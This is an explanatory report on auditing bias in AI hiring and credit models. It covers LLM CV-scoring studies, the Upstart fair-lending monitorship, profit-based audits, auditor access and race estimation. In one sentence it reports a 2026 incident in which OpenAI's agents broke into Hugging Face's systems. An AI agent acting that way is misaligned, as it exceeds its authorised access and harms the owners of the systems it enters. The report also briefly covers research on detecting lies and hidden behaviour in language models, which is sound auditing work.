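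The pattern persisted each time the researchers changed the set-up. They ran these tests on GPT-3.5, whose disparities were about average. They reworded the instructions, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and removed the interviews so that it saw only CVs. They also replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

Another 2024 study had the opposite result on race. University of Washington researchers found that language models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and ranked Black men's names lower in nearly every test, according to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026). The 85% figure measures how often white-associated names came out ahead, not by how much, so a tiny but consistent advantage could produce the same figure as a large one. The study used models that measure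 how closely a CV resembles a job description, which is a different task from asking a chatbot to score an applicant.

Results from 2025 were also mixed. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 randomised CVs. The models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men than to White men with similar qualifications. The differences would change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

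In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. The differences favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Short instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed these differences.

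In the 2026 test described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo slightly favoured White-sounding names, the opposite of what Gaebler and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. The interviews and the diverse school district cannot easily explain the difference, because Gaebler and colleagues removed both and still saw higher scores for minority applicants. Other possible explanations include the type of job, the names, the exact model version and the form of the answer, since Gao and colleagues counted decisions to accept or reject, while Gaebler and colleagues compared average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

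An audit's result can depend heavily on the cut-off used to turn scores into decisions. When Gaebler and colleagues applied cut-offs to GPT-3.5's scores for the real Texas applicants, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants if only a score of 5 counted as success. White applicants did better if a 4 was enough, and the groups were nearly equal with a cut-off of 3. The sample was too small to measure these differences precisely, but two auditors who chose different cut-offs could report opposite results from the same scores.

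Training is another likely cause. Gaebler and colleagues point out that language models learn from human writing, which contains old prejudices, and that developers then train them further to avoid discriminatory answers. That further training might correct too little for one kind of job and too much for another. Developers also train each new version differently, so an employer cannot assume that a result for last year's model applies to the current one.

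Averaging these studies would repeat the mistake of pooling warehouse and finance jobs, and might suggest that language models have little racial bias. An applicant faces one model, with one set of instructions and one cut-off. To find out whether that combination is biased, an auditor has to test it on the kinds of jobs the employer uses it for, and test it again when any part changes.

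## What independent audits of credit models have found

Auditors of credit models can often check a model's predictions against repayment records, while hiring auditors lack comparable data. Two outside teams have studied US online lenders using the lenders' own data. One found that Upstart's model led to lower approval rates for Black applicants than for White applicants. The other found that loans to Black borrowers on an unnamed platform earned less than other loans, a sign that the platform charged those borrowers too little for their risk. Both findings can be true, but a lender that corrected one problem could make the other worse.

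### How Upstart came to be audited

Upstart runs a platform that prices and approves personal loans funded by banks and investors. Its model considers applicants' education as well as their credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that loans priced this way cost people who had attended minority-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, and five US senators wrote to the company with their own concerns.

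That December, Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund signed the *Auditing Agreement* (2020), which made the law firm Relman Colfax the independent monitor of Upstart's model. Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million, whatever the monitor found, and to adopt the monitor's recommendations. The Center and the Fund promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination during the agreement, unless Upstart refused a recommendation. All three parties could comment on drafts, but Relman Colfax had the final say.

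The agreement also kept Upstart's specific test results out of the public reports, so readers can learn that a gap exceeded a threshold but not how large it was.

Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the income figures so that minority-serving colleges, as a group, had the same average as other colleges. Relman Colfax tested only the revised model, so its findings neither confirm nor refute the original complaint.

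### Approvals, prices and proxies

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes how Upstart decides on loan applications. The model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or repay early, which would cost the lender interest. A pricing program turns the prediction into an interest rate. If that rate is above every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart declines the application.

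The monitor studied people who applied in the first quarter of 2021 and met the basic requirements of at least one partner bank. It estimated race from names and addresses, and gave every application the same loan amount and term. For approvals it used the impact ratio with a threshold of 0.90, stricter than the four-fifths rule. Its reasoning was that developers can predict the effect of changing an automated model fairly precisely, so smaller gaps are worth investigating. For interest rates it used the standardised mean difference:

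$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{group's average rate} - \text{comparison group's average rate}}{\text{standard deviation of all rates}}$$

The monitor investigated further only if the gap between groups' average rates was more than 0.30 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were six percentage points, for example, a group could pay 1.8 points more on average without exceeding the threshold.

Only the approval ratio for Black applicants was below the 0.90 threshold, and it was still below it in early 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher interest rates, though none of these gaps exceeded 0.30. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024) overstated these findings by saying that the monitor had found no pricing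 disparities, as did an Upstart executive who made a similar claim.

Price gaps and approval gaps are also linked, because a bank with a low maximum rate declines people whom a bank with a higher maximum would accept and charge more. The monitor used the limits of a large partner bank with the highest maximum rate, so the approval gap might have been wider at a stricter bank.

Relman Colfax also checked for close proxies, meaning inputs that help the model only or mainly because they reveal a protected trait. It tried to predict each borrower's race from Upstart's inputs and measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a model finds more members of a group with fewer false alarms. Guessing from each group's share of the population scored 0.434, and the best model using Upstart's inputs scored 0.495. Relman Colfax concluded that the individual inputs were not strong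 predictors of race.

For age, however, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that the score for predicting whether someone was at least 62 rose from 0.062 to 0.557. This is unsurprising because many credit variables measure time, such as how long someone has had an account. The monitor then trained separate models on younger and older borrowers. The age-related inputs still improved accuracy within at least one group, so they contained information about risk beyond age.

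A complex model also combines its inputs into new internal variables. These tests could not examine those variables, so they could not rule out triangulation, where a combination of inputs reveals a borrower's group.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Showing an approval gap is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. Different models can predict repayment about equally well while approving different people, so the monitor looked for a model with a smaller gap.

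The monitor removed different combinations of inputs, retrained the model on the rest and adjusted the settings that control training. It then measured each candidate model's accuracy and approval ratios. Even 100 inputs allow about $10^{30}$ combinations, so the monitor used a search program to choose which ones to try. A candidate also could not create a new gap above the thresholds for another group, significantly widen an existing one, or predict another group's risk much less accurately.

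Adversarial debiasing uses a second model to detect disparities in the first and provide feedback that helps reduce them. Hurlin and colleagues instead gave every applicant the same value for one input and left the model otherwise unchanged. In their data on retail borrowers, this could remove the gender disparity while preserving overall accuracy.

The hardest question was how much accuracy Upstart should have to give up. Upstart tests a model by dividing its loan records into parts, holding out one part at a time, training on the others and measuring the error on the part it held out. Suppose the original model approves 50% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.80. An alternative approves 50% and 43%, which raises the ratio to 0.86. Their errors on five parts, in invented points, are:

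| Part held out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 970 | 990 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,030 | 1,000 |
| Alternative | 974 | 996 | 1,005 | 1,014 | 1,036 | 1,005 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Relman Colfax's method measures the uncertainty in the original model's average error. The five errors have a standard deviation of 22.4, so the standard error of the average is

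$$\frac{22.4}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 10$$

The original's average error could therefore easily be anywhere from 990 to 1,010. The alternative's average of 1,005 is within that range, so the monitor would accept it.

Upstart's method uses the differences in the bottom row. They vary so little that their standard error is only about 0.45, and the average difference of 5 is 11 times as large. By this test the alternative is clearly less accurate, and Upstart would reject it. The two methods disagree because some parts of the data are harder for both models to predict. This makes each model's error vary widely but leaves the difference between their errors steady.

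### Both sides of the impasse

In the real audit the standard error was also 10 points. The monitor concentrated on two candidates:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Within the 10-point range | Yes | No |
| Change in loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Models 2 and 4 both improved approval ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants. Model 4 would have raised the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group, but the monitor considered its loss of accuracy too large and would probably have recommended Model 2.

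Upstart argued that the monitor's method was statistically unsound and would reduce accuracy too much. Upstart earns a fee for each loan, so it would have gained from the extra lending, but its partners would have borne the losses and might have taken their money elsewhere. Upstart generally adopts a new model if it reduces error by as little as one point and the improvement is statistically significant, so a loss of 4.8 points is not trivial by that standard.

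Relman Colfax replied that a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter in practice. Upstart already accepts some uncertainty about error whenever it deploys a model. The profit estimates assumed that the original model's predictions were correct, although it overpredicted defaults. They also left out people the model had declined who would have repaid. Model 2 predicted default as well as the original did, so its extra error presumably came from predicting early repayment.

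The monitor also tested a simplified model trained on loans made before December 2018. An alternative with smaller disparities had 8.9 points more error on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points more on loans from early 2019. This suggests small differences in testing may not last once a model is in use. However, the monitor had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to decide which inputs to remove, so the alternative may have had an unfair advantage.

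Upstart's comparison is better for telling whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the loss of accuracy matters. The monitor's range is also an awkward way to judge that, because it depends on how much testing a lender does. Relman Colfax calculated that the range would shrink to about five points with the 15 or more comparisons Upstart normally makes, although it thought five points too narrow. A lender with more data could therefore reject an alternative that a smaller lender would have to accept, even if both stood to lose the same share of profit. A limit based on money, or on the loss of accuracy a lender already tolerates before rebuilding a model, would avoid this problem.

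Upstart replaced its model before the monitor, Relman Colfax, had finished, so Relman Colfax recommended its method rather than Model 2 itself. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart rejected this recommendation but adopted nearly all the others, including the 0.90 threshold. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this claim. Upstart also proposed a special programme offering lower rates to traditionally disadvantaged applicants, but the two groups and the monitor declined to collaborate on it.

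No court has settled whether an alternative model must be as accurate as the original. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court could require this, but warned that lenders would then rarely adopt an alternative, because developers have already tuned the original to do as well as possible on the chosen measure.

### An audit based on profit

In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US platform made in 2019. They had access to every variable its underwriting model used. Their test comes from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged that group too much.

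For example, suppose a lender charges 20% on one-year loans because it expects 10% of borrowers to default, and it recovers nothing from those who do. Its return is $0.90 \times 1.20 - 1$, or 8%. If 12% of one group default, the return from that group is $0.88 \times 1.20 - 1$, or 5.6%. To earn 8%, the lender would have to charge that group about 22.7%.

Real borrowers repay monthly, so the researchers added up each group's payments and calculated the internal rate of return, $r$, which solves

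$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} = 0$$

Here $C_t$ is the lender's net income in month $t$, which is negative when the lender pays out the loans. The researchers converted the monthly rate into an annual one.

| Group | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| White borrowers | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |
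| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |

The lender's returns on loans to Hispanic and Asian borrowers were within the range shown for White borrowers. Black borrowers paid rates 0.8 points higher than White borrowers on average, but the difference did not make up for their higher default rate. Women paid nearly the same rates as men but defaulted less often, so the lender earned more from them.

The researchers considered two explanations other than bias. One was that lenders may accept lower returns on safer loans, but this lender aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and men, whose loans were riskier on average. The other was that these borrowers may have been better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. To test this, the researchers used data on 125,345 later applications to estimate returns if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they requested, and they found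 the same gaps.

A more likely cause is poor calibration. The lender withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables. This substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and overestimated how often women would. Consistent with this, at any given interest rate the lender charged, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women slightly less often than men. The researchers could not determine why. One possibility is that groups differ in access to informal help, such as relatives who can lend money in an emergency.

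Adding race and gender to the substitute model corrected its calibration. The researchers estimated that using such a model would lower approval rates by about three percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by about 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers. But US law forbids lenders from using race or gender this way, so a lender would have to find other information that predicts the same differences.

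### Why both audits can be right

The Upstart monitor compared approval rates among applicants, while Coots and colleagues compared returns among people who received loans. One lender could show both patterns. Suppose a model approves everyone whose predicted risk of default is below 15%, and that 600 of 1,000 White applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants qualify. The impact ratio is 0.75. Suppose also that the model predicts an average risk of 10% for each group's borrowers, but 10% of the White borrowers and 12% of the Black borrowers default. With the one-year loans described above, the lender earns 8% from White borrowers and 5.6% from Black borrowers.

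This lender approves fewer Black applicants and undercharges those it approves. Raising its risk estimates for Black applicants could equalise its returns but would widen the approval gap, while lowering them to narrow the gap would make it lose more on each loan.

Coots and colleagues object that a low approval ratio may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. They also reject the common remedy of adjusting for risk factors, because if a model ignores race, an auditor who adjusts for every input it uses will find that race has no effect, however badly the model estimates one group's risk. Relman Colfax defends the unadjusted ratio on the grounds that traditional credit criteria can themselves cause a disparity, and that adjusting for them would assume nothing fairer could replace them. Relman Colfax uses the ratio only to decide whether to look for an alternative.

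Approval ratios also depend on who applies. A lender that advertises only to people likely to qualify could have nearly equal approval rates across groups even if its advertising excluded many disadvantaged people.

The profit test has a different weakness, since it reveals little about discrimination in approvals. If a lender rejected Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly, its returns would still be equal across groups. The test also needs years of repayment records, and Coots and colleagues had to estimate race and gender from names, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they were. But it can detect when a lender charges one group more because people in that group are less likely to shop around. The researchers note that US courts have rejected "market forces" as a justification for such differences.

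Default rates are simpler to calculate than returns but easier to misread. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved people in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 8%, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Comparing returns largely avoids this problem, because a lender that estimates risk accurately charges riskier borrowers more.

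### How lenders test their own models

Most testing of credit models happens inside lenders. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people who work on this testing, including engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated team. These teams usually sort models by risk, check for inputs that might act as proxies, and test the riskiest models for disparate impact.

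The search for alternatives was often weaker than the Upstart monitor's. Most teams removed one input at a time and retrained the model, a method that several interviewees considered outdated for complex models. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the original's.

Many firms would accept almost no loss of accuracy. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that a ".000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different". The AUC measures how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. Other interviewees pointed out that the same firms might let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Relman Colfax had made a similar argument about consistency. Even when a team finds a good alternative, business executives can reject it and accept the legal risk.

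Many lenders also keep data on race from their model builders, to avoid claims of disparate treatment. At some firms, the builders cannot see the results of the bias tests either. One engineer described colleagues who were told only that they had to change a model, and had to guess how. Another firm gave its builders an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could use it, because repeated tries could indirectly reveal demographic information.

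People interviewed by Black and colleagues said that regulators' routine examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did. But examinations are confidential, so outsiders rarely see the test results or the memos in which lenders justify a disparity. Some interviewees said the paperwork was meant to satisfy the examiner rather than to find a fairer model. Black and colleagues did not interview anyone from smaller lenders, and interviewees may have described their employers' practices too favourably. The interviews took place before a 2026 change to federal credit rules weakened the pressure from regulators.

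### Two state inquiries

State authorities can demand records that journalists and academics cannot, and they sometimes publish what they find. In 2019 Apple faced public criticism because its credit card appeared to give women much lower limits than comparable men. One customer complained that his limit was 20 times his wife's. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state and reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination by Goldman Sachs, the card's issuer. It explained that spouses who share their finances can still have different credit histories. It also criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency, which left applicants unable to understand the decisions.

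In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, after alleging that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Like the admission-test averages that Upstart had dropped five years earlier, that rate describes an applicant's college rather than the applicant. Earnest agreed to test its models and report to the state. Because the case settled, no court decided whether using the default rate was unlawful.

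## How much access and independence an audit needs

State investigators can demand a lender's records, but most auditors see only what the provider agrees to give them. Providers often withhold information because their models are trade secrets and their records contain personal data. A provider that pays for an audit, limits its scope and approves the report can also influence the result without altering any answers.

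### What each kind of access can answer

| What the auditor gets | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Answers to the auditor's own queries | How the model treats chosen applicants, including kinds of people who have not applied yet |
| Scores as well as decisions | How a different cut-off would change the gap |
| Parameters | Which inputs raise or lower a score |
| Training data | Whether the examples came mostly from one group |
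| Training code and settings | What the developer built the model to aim for |
| Decision logs | What happened to the people who really applied |
| Documentation | What the provider says the system is for, and how it tested it |
| Applicants' protected traits | Which group each decision belongs to |

Training data and code are weak evidence of how a finished model behaves. Cen and Alur point out that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the developer's other choices. A lopsided training set is reason to suspect bias, but the auditor still has to test the model.

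Training code can reveal causes that outputs don't. Around 2017, one of Facebook's formulas for ranking posts gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had read the formula earlier could have asked Facebook to justify it.

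Searching for a less discriminatory alternative requires the most access. Upstart's monitor removed inputs and retrained the model, which it could not have done with queries alone. Upstart's contract with the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund let the company withhold source code and details of its algorithms only if the monitor did not reasonably need them, and the monitor decided whether it did.

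### The argument over black-box access

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors should always have at least black-box access. With it, auditors can query the finished model without the provider revealing how it works, and can repeat the same test after the provider rebuilds the model. Their claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a provider can answer an auditor from a different model. They accept that some audits need more access, for example when a legal case depends on what the developer intended.

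*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is more critical of black-box audits. Auditors cannot try every input, so the results depend on which ones they think of, and they miss rare failures. They also cannot examine the system's parts separately, so an output filter may hide a problem in the model behind it. And a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased.

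With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output, and so find failures faster than by trial and error. The CV tool that deducted points for career breaks passed every name-swapping test, but if it is a logistic regression, the auditor can see the deduction in its weights. The weights of a large neural network are much harder to interpret.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the provider's own test results. They suggest that a provider could protect its trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis they like on its servers without copying the model's parameters. They want auditors to always disclose what access they had, so that readers can judge the findings.

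Much of the case for white-box access concerns large generative models and hidden behaviour, such as harmful answers that appear only after an unusual prompt. Comparing two groups' selection rates is simpler and may not need the same access.

### Varying access, queries and computing power together

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how much each resource helps. For the fairness task, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. They rewarded some for a large demographic parity gap and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps. Each classifier had five inputs, including the person's group, and fewer than 900 parameters.

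A second neural network, called a probe, served as the auditor. It received a batch of 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses and estimated the gap. The researchers trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had measured, and tested it on 253 others. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only yes-or-no decisions. Higher levels added the score and then the values inside each of the classifier's three hidden layers. The researchers measured computing power by the size of the probe, which ranged from 500 to 200,000 parameters.

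| Resource increased | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Queries, with probes of 10,000 parameters or more | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Size of the probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |

A gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

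The benefit of a larger probe comes partly from the study's design. With 100 queries per batch, the smallest probes had so many inputs that the researchers could give each layer only one or two neurons. A sample of 100 is also small for an auditor who just counts decisions. Divided equally between two groups with selection rates near 50%, it gives a standard error of about ten percentage points in the measured gap. With 10,000 queries, the error falls to one point. Goyal and colleagues measured the true gaps by counting each classifier's decisions on 10,000 cases, and an auditor who can send that many queries can do the same without a probe or access to the model's internals.

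Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. In this task, a simulated provider sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a similar person who had received the opposite decision. The researchers measured success by the AUC, here the chance that the probe rates a false response as more suspicious than an honest one. With only yes-or-no decisions, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. When the probe also had access to the score and all the hidden layers, the AUC rose to about 0.69 on average. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

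An AUC of 0.69 means the probe gets about three comparisons in ten wrong, which is too many to support an accusation. The simulated provider handed over genuine internal values from the other person's case, and the study did not test a provider that forged them. Verification queries can expose false answers without access to the model's internals.

The study therefore supports Casper and colleagues when the auditor distrusts the provider, and Cen and Alur when the provider answers honestly and the task is to measure a gap. It provides little evidence about finding the cause of a gap, which it did not test.

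These classifiers are also far simpler than most deployed systems. With five synthetic inputs, they are not very different from a basic credit model with a few dozen, but a language model that reads CVs has billions of parameters. In a third task, detecting lies, Goyal and colleagues did use language models of up to 72 billion parameters. Full access raised the AUC by 0.21 for one model and only 0.08 for another, so an access rule based on one model may not suit another.

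### When nobody recorded the applicants' race

The probe in the fairness task always received each person's group, and every batch was split evenly between the two groups. Real auditors often lack such complete data. Bommasani and colleagues could not place 62% of pymetrics applicants in any of the four racial groups they studied, mainly because the data did not record those applicants' race. They could not estimate it either, because they did not have applicants' names.

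US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race, but the law generally bars other lenders from asking about it. This rule is meant to prevent discrimination, but it also makes discrimination harder to measure. *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, estimated race instead. The bureau checked its method on mortgage applicants, whose race it knew.

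The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the probability of belonging to race $r$ is

$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r)\,P(s \mid r)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r')\,P(s \mid r')\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Suppose a population is 80% White and 20% Black. A certain surname belongs to one in 1,000 White people and three in 1,000 Black people. One in 10,000 White people and four in 10,000 Black people live in a certain neighbourhood. For someone with that surname and address, multiplying each group's population share by its relative rates for the surname and neighbourhood gives $0.8 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.8$ for White and $0.2 \times 3 \times 4 = 2.4$ for Black. The probability that the person is Black is $2.4/(0.8 + 2.4)$, or 75%.

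The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) notes that this can fail for broad categories. For example, the census counts people of Indian and Korean descent as Asian, although their surnames differ and they tend to live in different places. According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census also undercounts minorities and omits many of their rarer surnames from its tables. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) adapts the method for LinkedIn members and describes a variant that adds first names. It acknowledges that disparities calculated from such estimates can still be biased.

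### How the estimates distort a gap

Even good estimates of race can give a badly wrong estimate of a disparity. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. In group A, 70 people live in a rich neighbourhood and 30 in a poor one. In group B, the numbers are reversed. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points.

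An analyst who knows only people's addresses might assign each person to their most likely group. This puts everyone in the rich neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the poor one in group B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

The analyst could instead count each person in the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, and do the reverse in the poor one. This weighting gives exactly 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours alike. Suppose the lender approves 90% of group A and 60% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% and 10% in the poor one. Weighting now misses half the gap:

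| How the lender decides | True gap | Gap by likeliest group | Gap by weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By neighbourhood alone | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B also does worse than its neighbours | 50 points | 62 points | 25 points |

Weighting counts part of the neighbours' approvals as group B's, so it hides unequal treatment of people who live side by side, which is often what an auditor most wants to find.

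Both kinds of error have had practical consequences. Chen and colleagues report that estimated race supported a $98 million fine against a car-loan company, and that critics objected because such estimates appeared to exaggerate disparities. As an example of understatement, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of small-business loans in which weighting by surname and address gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the researchers estimated race from images.

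McCartan and colleagues correct the error by using surnames differently. They assume that a surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. In a simplified version that ignores location, let $\phi_s$ be the share of people with surname $s$ who belong to group A, and let $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ be the two groups' approval rates. The approval rate for that surname should then be

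$$\phi_s\,\beta_A + (1-\phi_s)\,\beta_B$$

Suppose 70% of applicants with one surname belong to group A, and the lender approves 60% of all applicants with that surname. For another surname, 30% belong to group A and the lender approves 40% of all applicants. A difference of 40 points in group membership goes with a difference of 20 points in approvals, so the gap in approval rates between the groups is 20/0.4, or 50 points. In practice, analysts fit the equation to thousands of surnames at once.

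McCartan and colleagues tested their corrected method on North Carolina voters, whose race is on record. The rates at which Black and White voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 points. The usual method estimated a gap of 24.1 points, and the corrected method estimated 48.5. In a partly simulated test on Los Angeles mortgages, Fisher and colleagues reduced the typical error in the Black-White impact ratio from 10.6 points to 2.2, partly by using applicants' incomes when estimating race. An error of 10.6 points could make a true ratio of 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule, look like a passing 0.86.

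The correction fails if the system reacts to names themselves, as some language models do in correspondence tests, so it works better for a credit model that never receives the applicant's name than for a tool that reads CVs. New York City's ban on estimating race avoids these errors but leaves out everyone whose race is unknown.

### Who pays, who decides and who publishes

An auditor's independence depends on who pays, who sets the scope, who holds the data and who may publish. The three best-documented agreements divide these powers differently:

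| | Audit of pymetrics' code | Stanford agreement with pymetrics | Upstart monitorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | From pymetrics, through a university grant | None in the agreement | From Upstart, up to $1.75 million |
| Scope | Agreed beforehand | A research plan attached to the agreement | Tests chosen by the monitor after consulting all parties |
| Data | On a virtual machine that pymetrics set up | Copies held by the university | Supplied by Upstart as the monitor requires |
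| Publication | After 30 days for repairs | After a 30-day review | A public summary without specific test results |

Wilson and colleagues, who audited pymetrics' code, defended taking the company's money. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as independent, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would work for nothing. They published their contract and budget, and the grant did not depend on their findings. But they co-wrote their peer-reviewed paper about the audit with pymetrics staff, which makes the paper less independent than the separate report.

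Upstart's monitor had similar protection. Its fee could not depend on its conclusions, and Upstart needed good cause to dismiss the monitor. But if the work cost more than $600,000 in the first year, the parties had to negotiate savings, which could mean fewer reports.

The scope of the pymetrics audit probably limited its findings more than paying the auditor did, because an unpaid auditor who also left out combined demographic groups and deployed models would have missed the same disparities.

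Wilson and colleagues kept their tests secret from pymetrics so that it could not prepare for them. Upstart, by contrast, could review the monitor's methods before each new kind of test. This gave the company a chance to correct mistakes, but also time to prepare. Preparation was less of a risk than in a test that relies on the provider's answers, because the monitor analysed loan data and trained alternative models itself.

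Researchers who hold a copy of the data have more freedom than those who work on the company's machine, but that freedom can be temporary. Under the Stanford agreement, Pymetrics could not veto the findings. It could only ask the researchers to remove confidential information or to delay publication by up to 30 more days for a patent application. However, either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the university would then have had to stop using the data. The researchers would have kept the right to publish, but they might have had few findings to report if the agreement had ended early.

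The researchers' access ended on 31 December 2025, and the agreement required the university to delete the data within 24 hours. Their paper appeared at a conference the following June. Checking the results against the original records would now require the company's permission.

Restrictions on publication also varied. At pymetrics' request, Wilson and colleagues removed a section of their report that explained how the company trained its models. The Stanford team could publish impact ratios for whole occupations and counts of affected positions. Upstart's monitor could say publicly whether it had found a disparity, raise concerns about publicly known inputs and discuss fairer alternatives, but it could not publish Upstart's specific results on any test. The agreement also called for everyone involved to avoid, as far as reasonably possible, suggesting in the public reports that Upstart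 was legally liable.

Other AI companies have imposed tighter terms. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

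Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing data voluntarily. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors of hiring systems to give researchers access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

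## Testing without the company's permission

If a vendor refuses to share data, outsiders can still test its hiring platform by signing up as ordinary users. Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the Northeastern researchers who later audited pymetrics' code, planned such a test in the 2010s. They intended to create profiles for fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and see whether a site's ranking of the candidates depended on race, gender or age. Consumer Reports calls this kind of research a "sock puppet audit". It is a correspondence test in which the researchers invent the employer as well as the applicants.

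Wilson and Mislove planned to pay any fees and to state in every posting and profile that it was not real. That notice protects real job seekers, but it could spoil a test of today's language models by changing the scores they give.

The target sites included LinkedIn, Monster and Glassdoor. The researchers acknowledged that their plan would break the sites' rules against fake accounts or false information. Before they began, they and others sued the US government in June 2016 to establish that they could not be prosecuted for breaking those rules.

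### Computer-misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison. In March 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Act.

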